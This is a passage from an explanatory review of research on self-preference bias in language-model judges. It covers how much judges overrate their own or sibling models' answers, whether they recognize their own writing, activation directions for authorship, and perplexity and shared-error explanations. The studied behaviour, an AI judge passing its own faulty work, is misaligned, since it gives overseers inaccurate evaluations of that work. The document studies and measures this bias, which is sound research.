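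On HealthBench, the same kinds of checks had mixed effects. When the comparison included only models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, but Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. When a ratio is close to 1, the choice of comparison models can therefore determine whether it falls above or below 1.

### How far scores move on HealthBench

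Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on whole HealthBench scores, which weight the criteria by importance. For each pair of judge and judged model, they subtracted the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all models. The result is how much more the judge overrates that model than it overrates models on average.

Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. Gemma 3 4B clearly favored its own answers, because it overrated the two Llama models by only 1.6 and 0.5 points even though their reference scores were lower than its own. Poor judging could still explain part of its 10.9 points, since it tends to raise the scores of all weak models.

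The other judges don't show a consistent pattern. Seven of the twelve overrated themselves and five underrated themselves, including Gemma 3 12B (by 2.1 points) and gpt-oss-120B (by 1.1). Llama 4 Scout, which was strict about its own failures, still overrated itself by 2.6 points. The two measures can disagree because the ratio counts only failures that a judge passes, while the score also depends on good answers it rejects.

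In a regression on individual verdicts, authorship increased wrongly favorable verdicts more on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health than on others. The increase was also larger on negative criteria, which describe faults such as being too wordy, but by a smaller margin. The estimate for communication is very imprecise, with an interval for the odds ratio of about 1.1 to 38. On average over all twelve judges, authorship had no detectable effect of its own, because some judges favored their own outputs, others were hard on theirs, and these biases canceled out.

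### Pairs, scores or rubrics

Most of the evidence in the previous section came from pairwise comparison, which may produce more bias than other formats. Pombal and colleagues tested this on IFEval with their nine open-weight judges. Every format gave the judge the same list of instructions. The judge either checked one instruction at a time, checked all of them at once, reported the fraction that the answer satisfied, or picked the better of two answers after seeing each pair in both orders.

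Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other formats. Rubrics and direct scores gave similar results, so splitting a verdict into yes/no criteria doesn't clearly reduce the bias compared with asking for a number. Checking one instruction at a time produced slightly more bias than checking them all together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers side by side helps a judge recognize its own, but this experiment didn't test that explanation.

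The direct score in this comparison was unusually narrow because the judge only had to count satisfied instructions. Asking a judge to rate an answer's general quality from 1 to 10 leaves more room for taste and might produce more bias. The proprietary models, including GPT-5, were used only in the version with one instruction at a time.

A judge's separate verdicts can be used to rank answers without comparing them side by side. When judges checked one instruction at a time and overrated an answer that should have lost, that answer tied in at least 88% of cases and won in the rest. Usually, the judge missed a fault in the worse answer, which made it look equal to the better one.

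### The judge itself or its family

On the code tests, judges also favored related models, sometimes as much as themselves or more. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio was 1.71 for its own failures and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15 for its own failures and 11.91 for gpt-oss-120B's, which means it passed about 22% of gpt-oss-120B's failures. gpt-oss-120B favored GPT-5 (8.95) more than itself (5.97). GPT-5's failures may have been harder to spot, but the result also shows that a judge can be lenient toward code it didn't write.

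On HealthBench too, judges' bias toward related models follows the same pattern as their bias toward themselves. GPT-5's ratio for its relative was 1.37, while the Llama 4 models were about as strict with each other as with themselves (0.72 and 0.78). Replacing a judge with another model from its family would therefore remove little of the bias where it is largest.

### Medical answers ranked by 2026 models

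*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models as judges and found self-preference in all of them. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names. The main measure is the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so the measure doesn't credit or penalize a model for the quality of its writing.

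On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported win rates imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was below average but nearly the largest it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0.

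Part of the 1.22 comes from the other judges favoring their own answers. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down on average. If all eight judges favored their own answers equally, each would only have to move its own up by about 1.07 places to produce the measured 1.22.

Scores and ranks gave conflicting results for some judges. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A harsh grader can do both by giving its own answer a low score and competing answers even lower ones. The raw score comparison doesn't subtract this general harshness, so it doesn't measure self-preference bias as defined earlier. Win rates and ranks also conflicted for the two Qwen models, which preferred their own answers in only 30% and 19% of comparisons because those answers were the weakest, but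 still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

Removing the scoring criteria left the average almost the same, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Ansari and colleagues also tested simulated consultations, in which the eight models played the doctor and a ninth played the patient. All the judges again favored their own work on average, but by about half as much, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

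Favoritism toward a sibling model also seems to explain much of the pattern here. Judges ranked answers from their own family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Combined with the 1.22 for a judge's own answers, this implies that judges favor their own answers by roughly 1.4 places and their sibling's by roughly 1.2, both relative to unrelated judges. Ansari and colleagues didn't report the two preferences separately, and they caution that separating them properly would take more models per family and repeated answers.

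The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so these results measure only disagreement between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives weight to something that doctors also value and the other judges don't account for, some of its 2.94-place preference for its own answers could be correct. This is less plausible as an explanation for all eight judges, since each ranks its own answers higher than the others do.

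### Image captions

The pattern extends to models that judge text about images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve multimodal models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and score all 54,000 captions. They adjusted the average scores first for each judge's leniency and spread, then for how well each model's captions scored across the judges. The resulting measure is how many standard deviations higher a judge rates its own captions than the average judge does.

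All twelve models had positive self-preference values, with or without human captions as a reference. If the values were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,000 trials. With references, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02, while GPT-4o had 0.55 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.49. Qwen's value was low partly because another model, LLaVA-1.5, rated its captions so harshly that it stretched the scale. Without that judge, Qwen's value was 0.93.

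Because of the rescaling, these values show the direction of the bias better than its size. With twelve judges, no value can exceed about 3.3. If eleven judges give a model's captions nearly identical scores and the model rates its own captions slightly higher, its value will be near that limit even though the difference in points is tiny. Koyama and colleagues also found signs of favoritism among models built on Qwen, and from LLaVA-1.5 toward its successors, which reuse parts of its training data. They tested only captioning, and several of their models are small and older than those in the medical study.

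### Small effects and a null result

Self-preference bias exists but hardly affects the conclusions in *CAREBench*, a benchmark of 500 prompts about risks to children. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and also tested all three. They ran a regression on 7,489 verdicts, controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. Judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from their own family, with a log-odds coefficient of −0.350, which lowers the odds by about 30%. A response with a 30% chance of being rejected by an unrelated judge would therefore have about a 23% chance with a judge from its own family.

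The differences between models were much larger. The coefficient separating GPT-5.4's responses from those of Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.83, about five times the family effect, and the order of the models stayed the same after the adjustment. Opus 4.6 remained among the models with few failures when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed it from the panel, so its 70% weight in the panel's verdict probably does not fully explain its low failure rate of 7.0%.

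A test of revision found no detectable self-preference. Models from four mid-tier families wrote drafts for IFEval prompts, and the official checker confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. A model then accepted or rejected the edit, either as the draft's author in the same conversation or as a fresh reader. Over 85 comparisons, the rejection rates differed by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. The sample was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points, the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap on the code tests.

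The revision test also measures something narrower than the other tests do. If the fresh reader is the same model in a new conversation, any preference for its own style will affect both conditions equally, so the comparison can't detect it. The result is evidence that the model isn't especially reluctant to correct a draft it has just written, at least when the fault is easy to define. It doesn't show that the model would treat another model's draft the same way.

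## Do models recognize their own writing, and is that why they prefer it?

A judge might favor its own answers because it can tell which ones it wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed this explanation and tested it on three models. They defined self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others, without claiming that the model has a concept of itself. Defined this way, self-recognition and self-preference can each occur without the other, so only experiments can establish a link between them.

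### Recognition and preference in news summaries

The experiments used 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets with human-written summaries. XSUM pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B also summarized the articles. Each model then saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model, and was asked either which one it had written or which one it preferred. It could reply only "1" or "2".

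Panickssery and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to its own summary and averaged it over both orders. The mean over a dataset is a recognition score when the model is asked which summary it wrote, and a preference score when it is asked which it prefers. A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. Position bias was severe in the weaker models. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%.

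GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to guessing, with recognition scores on the two datasets of 0.535 and 0.481 for GPT-3.5 and 0.514 and 0.505 for Llama 2. All three models were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its own from those of the GPT models. Recognition was worse when a model saw a single summary and had to answer yes or no to whether it had written it. In that test, GPT-4 answered no for almost every summary, including its own.

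GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, with scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. But it may have written the best summaries, and three models are too few to tell whether recognition or quality explains the preference. The ranking by recognition doesn't hold on every task. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with short fables in which GPT-3.5 recognized its own writing more accurately than GPT-4, which scored below 50%.

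### Training a model to recognize itself

To vary recognition within one model, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summary pairs from 500 articles, with the correct author as the answer, and tested them on the other 500. They reported over 90% accuracy for both. They also trained control models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to answer "1" every time or at random. These are GPT-3.5's scores on XSUM after training on XSUM:

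| Training | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| Recognition, 2 examples | 0.631 | 0.618 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| Recognition, 500 examples | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| Length | 0.572 | 0.567 |
| Vowel count | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| Readability | 0.405 | 0.399 |
| Always "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Scores for self-recognition and self-preference rise and fall together, almost one for one. The effect also carried over between datasets. After training on CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-3.5 scored 0.764 for recognition and 0.787 for preference on XSUM.

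The Llama 2 results are harder to interpret. In the paper's detailed results, none of the recognition-trained versions has an average recognition score above 0.80, despite the reported accuracy of over 90%. One control version, trained to always answer "1", scores 0.949 on CNN/DailyMail. It should score about 0.5, because its choice depended on the order in almost 98% of pairs.

The control tasks tested whether fine-tuning of any kind would increase self-preference without affecting self-recognition. It didn't. The control models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the other models, which Panickssery and colleagues took as evidence that the link wasn't a side effect of fine-tuning.

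The controls also fit a simpler explanation. Training a model on one question may change its answers to the others, because every task shows two summaries and asks for "1" or "2". On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer summary had a recognition score of 0.169 and a preference score of 0.188. It wasn't trained on authorship, yet it rejected its own summaries on both questions, presumably because they were usually shorter. Similarly, a model trained to identify its own summary may keep picking it when asked which one it prefers. The two scores would then rise together even if recognition didn't cause preference.

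This explanation can't account for the link that existed before training. On XSUM, GPT-3.5's confidence that it wrote a summary already correlated with its preference for that summary (Kendall's tau of 0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1). But the same correlation would appear if the model relied on how good a summary seemed both to judge whether it wrote the summary and to decide which summary it preferred.

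### Could preference cause recognition?

A model might also identify its own summary by picking the better one. To argue against this reverse causation, Panickssery and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned models wrote better summaries than the originals. They excluded versions whose output had broken down (some wrote only "1" and "2"). Judges gave the remaining models' summaries an average preference score of 0.46 against the original models' summaries, where 0.5 is an even split. So better writing can't explain the stronger self-preference after fine-tuning.

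The check doesn't rule out a model that answers the authorship question by choosing the text it prefers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues found this pattern with a different set of prompts, in models that showed no consistent self-recognition and picked what seemed the best answer, whoever wrote it. It also describes mixed results from a third research group, with some models recognizing their own writing at rates clearly above chance.

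Panickssery and colleagues also put the source's name after each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped names, so it favored whichever summary carried its name. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. But on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 still preferred its own summaries when they carried another name (0.94 with correct names, 0.89 with swapped ones), and the names didn't affect Llama 2's preferences on either dataset. The XSUM result is evidence that information about authorship can change a preference, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 identifies the author when there is no name. The name "GPT-4" may also have helped a summary because of the model's reputation.

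These experiments show that training and labels can change self-preference, but they don't isolate recognition as the cause. Isolating it would require changing a model's ability to recognize its own text without changing the text itself or how the model answers two-choice questions. Panickssery and colleagues described their results as initial evidence that a model's general ability to recognize its text causes self-preference. Whether a model prefers a particular summary because it recognizes that summary is a separate question, which they suggested testing by rewording text to hide its author.

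They also had no human ratings of the summaries. They inferred that some of the preference was unearned because, when two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the scores they gave themselves added up to more than 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7 and GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.5 on the same pairs, the two models couldn't both be right about quality. However, two judges with different tastes could produce the same result without recognizing their own writing.

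### A direction for authorship inside Llama 3

Access to a model's internals lets researchers change recognition more directly. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) studied a small open chat model in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. The model was shown one text at a time and rated how likely each was to be its own. It rated its own text higher than a human's in 57% to 66% of cases on three datasets, and was close to chance on a fourth. The base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

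Ackerman and Panickssery then searched the chat model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They collected cases in which the model had correctly claimed or denied writing a text, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They also removed components associated with merely producing words such as "I" or "Yes". The result is a direction v, scaled to length 1, that they could add to an activation a or remove from it:

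$$\text{adding: } a \leftarrow a + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{removing: } a \leftarrow a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

The constant α sets the strength and sign of the change. At suitable strengths in the middle layers, adding v made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. In one example, the altered model claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits. Removing v reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Adding v had no effect on an unrelated task about recognizing names, so the direction doesn't simply make the model say yes.

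In another test, they added v only to the activations where the model read the text, not to those that produce the answer. This was enough to change which of two texts the model claimed as its own. The base model's activations along v were also higher for its own text, but they were unrelated to its answers, and removing v had no effect. So the signal seems to exist before chat training, and the model learns to use it afterward. The base model may also fail partly because it is poor at answering questions of any kind.

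It is less certain that v represents the model's own authorship. The texts with the highest values were cheerful and conversational, and those with the lowest were unpleasant or technical, which roughly matches what a chatbot's training rewards and discourages. Once Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from a person's, but it largely lost the ability to tell it from other chatbots' writing, so it may be recognizing the style of AI assistants in general. The experiments tested only claims of authorship, so they don't show whether adding v would raise the grade the model gives a text.

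### Signals that a model has but may not use

A model's activations contain more information about authorship than its answers suggest. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, write one- or two-sentence summaries of 8,192 BBC articles. They fed each summary back into the model that wrote it, averaged the activations, and trained a simple linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. Without seeing the article, the classifier ranked a random model summary above a random human one at least 98.5% of the time. Llama 3 8B's own answers had ranked its text above the human one only 61% of the time on similar BBC summaries.

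The comparison with human text again doesn't show whether the signal identifies one model or AI writing in general. Ardoin and colleagues distinguished two copies of the same model, but only after adding a different random vector to each copy's activations while it wrote. A classifier trained on labeled examples could then identify the copy almost perfectly. This is useful for tracing text to its source, but the classifier detects a signature that the researchers added.

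In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) give better evidence that models respond differently to their own text than to other models' text. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and one another's answers. They measured the entropy of each model's next-word predictions, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

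The effect also depends on training. It was absent in the base version of OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, it appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. After DPO, it also appeared when the text was in the user's part. This could matter for judges, which usually read the answers they grade as part of the user's message.

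G. and Lindsey found that a model's explicit reports can rely on a different mechanism. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and inserted the words "Haggis is" at the start of its reply. When asked afterward, the model usually reported the insertion. They then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. Across five topics, the probability of reporting an insertion fell from at least 0.56 to 0.16 or less. Changing the representation only along the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on the report, while the rest of the change produced the full effect.

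A judge in a new conversation has no earlier plan to compare with the text, so it can't use exactly this method. But the experiment is a reason to doubt that asking "did you write this?" measures everything a model detects about authorship. A judge could answer incorrectly and still process its own text differently from other text.

### The Assistant as the reference point

A model's judgment of whether it wrote a text depends on more than its weights. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 70B to adopt 22 personas, from a librarian to a dragon. Each persona wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The same model, acting as either one of the personas or the Assistant (the default character that chat training produces), then judged whether it had written each summary.

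The Assistant persona claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, the librarian persona's with 0.89, and the pirate persona's with only 0.05, even though the same weights generated all of them. The farther a persona was from the Assistant in the model's activations, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's text (a correlation of −0.88). This model seems to treat text in the Assistant's voice as its own. Using the same model as writer and judge would therefore not guarantee recognition if the two roles had very different instructions.

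Personas with unusual voices didn't simply claim whatever was closest to their own style. The pirate claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For these personas, the best predictor was how much less uncertain the judging persona e was about a text than the Assistant was:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_e(\text{text})$$

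H is the average entropy while reading a text. If H is 1.5 for the Assistant and 0.9 for the dragon, the difference of 0.6 makes the dragon more likely to claim the text as its own, whoever wrote it.

G. tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best references, and no other persona worked as well overall. For judges close to the Assistant, the Assistant was one of the worst references. This is possibly because the model treats authorship as a choice between two possible authors, with the Assistant as the default alternative, but G. didn't test this. The evidence comes from a single model and very short texts.

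### Believing a text is one's own

If recognition causes self-preference, a judge that identifies a text as its own should score it higher, even when it is wrong. Chae and colleagues tested this on selections of story elements, for which they had found no self-preference in blind judging. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a list of 200. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

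For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored about equally without labels. They then presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", with three repetitions. Because the labels didn't name a model, they avoided the problem of reputation in the earlier test with GPT-4. The average scores, from 1 to 7, were:

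| Actual source | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the actual source made no detectable difference. All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled "own" than when they were labeled "other". Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labeled "own" and lower scores to those labeled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their "own" scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered its "other" scores, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. Some of the effect may therefore be a penalty for work described as a language model's rather than a preference for the judge's own work.

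Labels also affected scores for full research proposals. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

The experiment separates a judge's belief about authorship from actual authorship more cleanly than fine-tuning does, because the same selection receives both labels. It supports one half of the causal argument, that information about authorship can change a judge's scores, but not the other half, that judges get this information from unlabeled text. In the blind trials, the selections carried a detectable signature, but the judges didn't favor their own. Prose offers many more clues than these selections, so judges might still recognize their own writing. The label effect matters most where a model learns from the prompt or conversation that it is grading its own work, as often happens in self-refinement.

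### The negative result for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Using a swap control, Roytburg and colleagues found no excess preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 on the two news datasets used in the original recognition claim. This weakens the claim most for GPT-4, the only one of the three original models that clearly recognized its own summaries without extra training. Its preference scores of 0.705 and 0.912 may mostly reflect good summaries and difficult comparisons. If so, GPT-4 could recognize its own writing without favoring it unfairly.

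The reanalysis was small. It used 59 and 104 of GPT-4's losing summaries on the two datasets, and 114 and 173 of GPT-3.5's. The quality of the substitutes is less of a concern for GPT-3.5, whose substitutes came from open models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Roytburg and colleagues didn't retest Llama 2 or the fine-tuned models, so the linear relation between recognition and preference still stands as a result about fine-tuning. But there is no clear case of the same effect in an ordinary judge. The larger Qwen and Llama models that still favored their own wrong answers after the swap would be better candidates, but the reanalysis didn't measure whether they recognized those answers.

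## Can a model favor its own output without recognizing it?

A judge could favor its own text even if it can't identify that text when asked. It may prefer text that it finds predictable, as its own text usually is. Researchers call this explanation familiarity. Another possible explanation is shared error, where the judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

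The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a text contains few surprises for a model. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, Ardoin and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model gives the three words in "Air scatters light" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the last word were "photons", with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 20.

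A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. A judge that rewards low perplexity will therefore favor its own text, but it will also favor equally predictable text by a person or another model.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reported an early sign of this. GPT-4 favored low-perplexity summaries more than expert annotators did, even though various other systems had written them. It also rated summaries lower when the source articles were less predictable, which the experts did not do. The perplexities were computed with GPT-3, so they only approximate how familiar the text was to GPT-4.

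### Judges and human voters compared

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the idea with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, most with a human vote for one of two models' answers. They first measured bias in eight judge models by taking how often each judge agreed with voters who preferred its own answer and subtracting how often it agreed with voters who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of votes for its own answers and 42.5% of votes for the other model's, a bias of 0.52 and the largest of the eight.

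This measure exaggerates the bias of a strong model, because some human votes are mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 92% of pairs and 5% of votes are wrong. People would vote for the other answer in 12.2% of pairs, close to the 12.4% in the data. A perfect judge would agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 62% of the votes against it, so its bias score would be 0.37. For the same reason, a weak model can get a negative score without being unfair to itself, as three of the eight judges may have done.

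Wataoka and colleagues ran the perplexity test on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they couldn't obtain perplexities for them. For each pair of answers, they computed the perplexity of both given the user's prompt. They then grouped the pairs by the difference and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Predictable text may also be clearer and better, so the human votes give an idea of how much preference for it is justified. For four of the six judges, preference depended more strongly on perplexity than it did for the human voters.

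Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs of answers that included the judge's own from those that didn't. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. For all six judges, their own answers had lower perplexity, on average, than the others'. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that the bias is mainly a preference for low perplexity rather than for the judge's own authorship.

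The evidence is missing for GPT-4, which showed the largest bias. Llama models up to version 3.1 also followed perplexity more closely than people did, but Chatbot Arena had no human votes on their answers, so this comparison covered only their judgments of other models' text. The experiment also didn't change the perplexity of any answer, so low-perplexity answers could share some other feature that judges reward more than voters do, such as a cautious opening sentence.

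### When perplexity identifies the author

Familiarity can explain self-preference only if a model's own text really is more predictable to it. Ardoin and colleagues tested this by using perplexity to distinguish four models' short news summaries from human ones. The figures show how often a random summary by the model had lower perplexity than a random human one, so 50% is chance:

| Model | With the article and prompt | Summary alone |
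|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1% | 52.3% |

For the Llama models, perplexity fails to identify the author only when it is computed without the article. A judge normally sees the task along with the answer, so this failure is weak evidence against familiarity as an explanation. But studies that compute perplexity from the answer alone may miss the effect. Without the article, the human summaries usually had lower perplexity under Ministral, possibly because its training data included some of them.

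### Does the preference disappear at equal perplexity?

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own answers the same as equally predictable answers from other models. Pombal and colleagues tested this with their nine open-weight judges by sorting the answers into four groups by perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, judges passed their own failed code answers 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.61. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, where the interval included 1. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers for reliable estimates.

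Some self-preference on code therefore remains among familiar answers. However, this group is broad, covering a quarter of all answers, and the judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones in it.

Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it didn't recognize. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78), and the intervals overlapped on IFEval. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference when the judge's own answer was worse. Both results are more consistent with recognition than with shared error, but familiarity could also produce them if a judge prefers the text it finds most predictable and also claims to have written it.

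Other evidence also counts against perplexity as a complete explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in perplexity. In the study by Chae and colleagues, judges showed no self-preference for their own selections of story elements without labels. Chae and colleagues argue that these selections should have been familiar to the judges, since each model had a distinctive pattern. But they inferred that familiarity from the pattern, which is less direct than measuring perplexity.

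A model can also prefer model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text when AI models chose between texts. If most chatbots find one another's prose familiar, a test that compares a model's text with human writing could show a strong preference for the model's text that has little to do with which model wrote it.

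### Style, training data and attention

Chen, Wang and colleagues changed the style of the answers to see whether the bias would shrink. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of gold judges. These are the DBG scores they highlight, in percentage points:

| Judge | Style after rewriting | Before | After |
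|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (chat) | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (chat) | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

Familiarity could explain the drop, because neither answer still has the judge's usual wording. So could recognition, because rewriting hides the author. DeepSeek-V3 may also have made the two answers more equal in quality. Suppose a judge votes at random, so it picks its own answer half the time, but its own answer is better only 30% of the time. Its DBG score is 20 points. If rewriting improves its answers so that they are better 43% of the time, the score drops to 7, even though the judge still votes at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared text representations before and after rewriting and found that the meaning changed little, but a small change in content can still affect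 quality.

They also fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations, UltraChat-200k. When each of the resulting models judged both its own answers and the other's, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own chat versions, which had different training data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. The paper also gives a second pair of scores under the same names (10.5 and 2.1), so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Shared training data would make the models' wording, mistakes and taste more alike, so this experiment can't separate the explanations.

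The third analysis looked at attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes text. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B as judges. Each version gave more attention to its own answers than the other version gave to those same answers. The researchers suggest that this contributes to self-preference, but they didn't test whether changing the attention would change the verdict. A model can also attend to a passage because it contains an error.

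### How shared mistakes can look like favoritism

Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. It grades 100 of its own wrong answers, repeats the mistake in 60 cases, and accepts those 60. It then grades 100 wrong answers from another model, makes the same mistake in 20 cases, and accepts those 20. Its false-positive rate is three times as high for its own work, even though authorship played no part in its grading. This still counts as self-preference bias, because the definition concerns how much a judge overrates its own text, whatever the cause.

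Real judges also accept wrong answers because they overlook faults. Let s be the share of wrong answers whose mistake the judge shares, and m the rate at which it accepts the rest. Then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = s + (1-s)\,m$$

With m at 10%, the two rates in the example become 64% and 28%, and their ratio falls from 3 to about 2.3. Careless judging can therefore make the effect look smaller than it is.

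Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and having the same architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

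Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge would always score 100% against its own key. When it was wrong, it marked correct answers wrong and accepted answers that made the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

The mechanism is clearest with the answer key, because the judge never reads anyone's reasoning. A judge that reads an answer may notice a mistake it made while writing. GPT-5, for example, caught most of its own failures on the code tests.

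### What each explanation predicts

Familiarity and shared error lead to different predictions when the text, the author or the judge changes:

| Change | Familiarity | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewords the judge's answer but keeps its mistake | Preference weakens if the new wording is less predictable | Preference stays the same |
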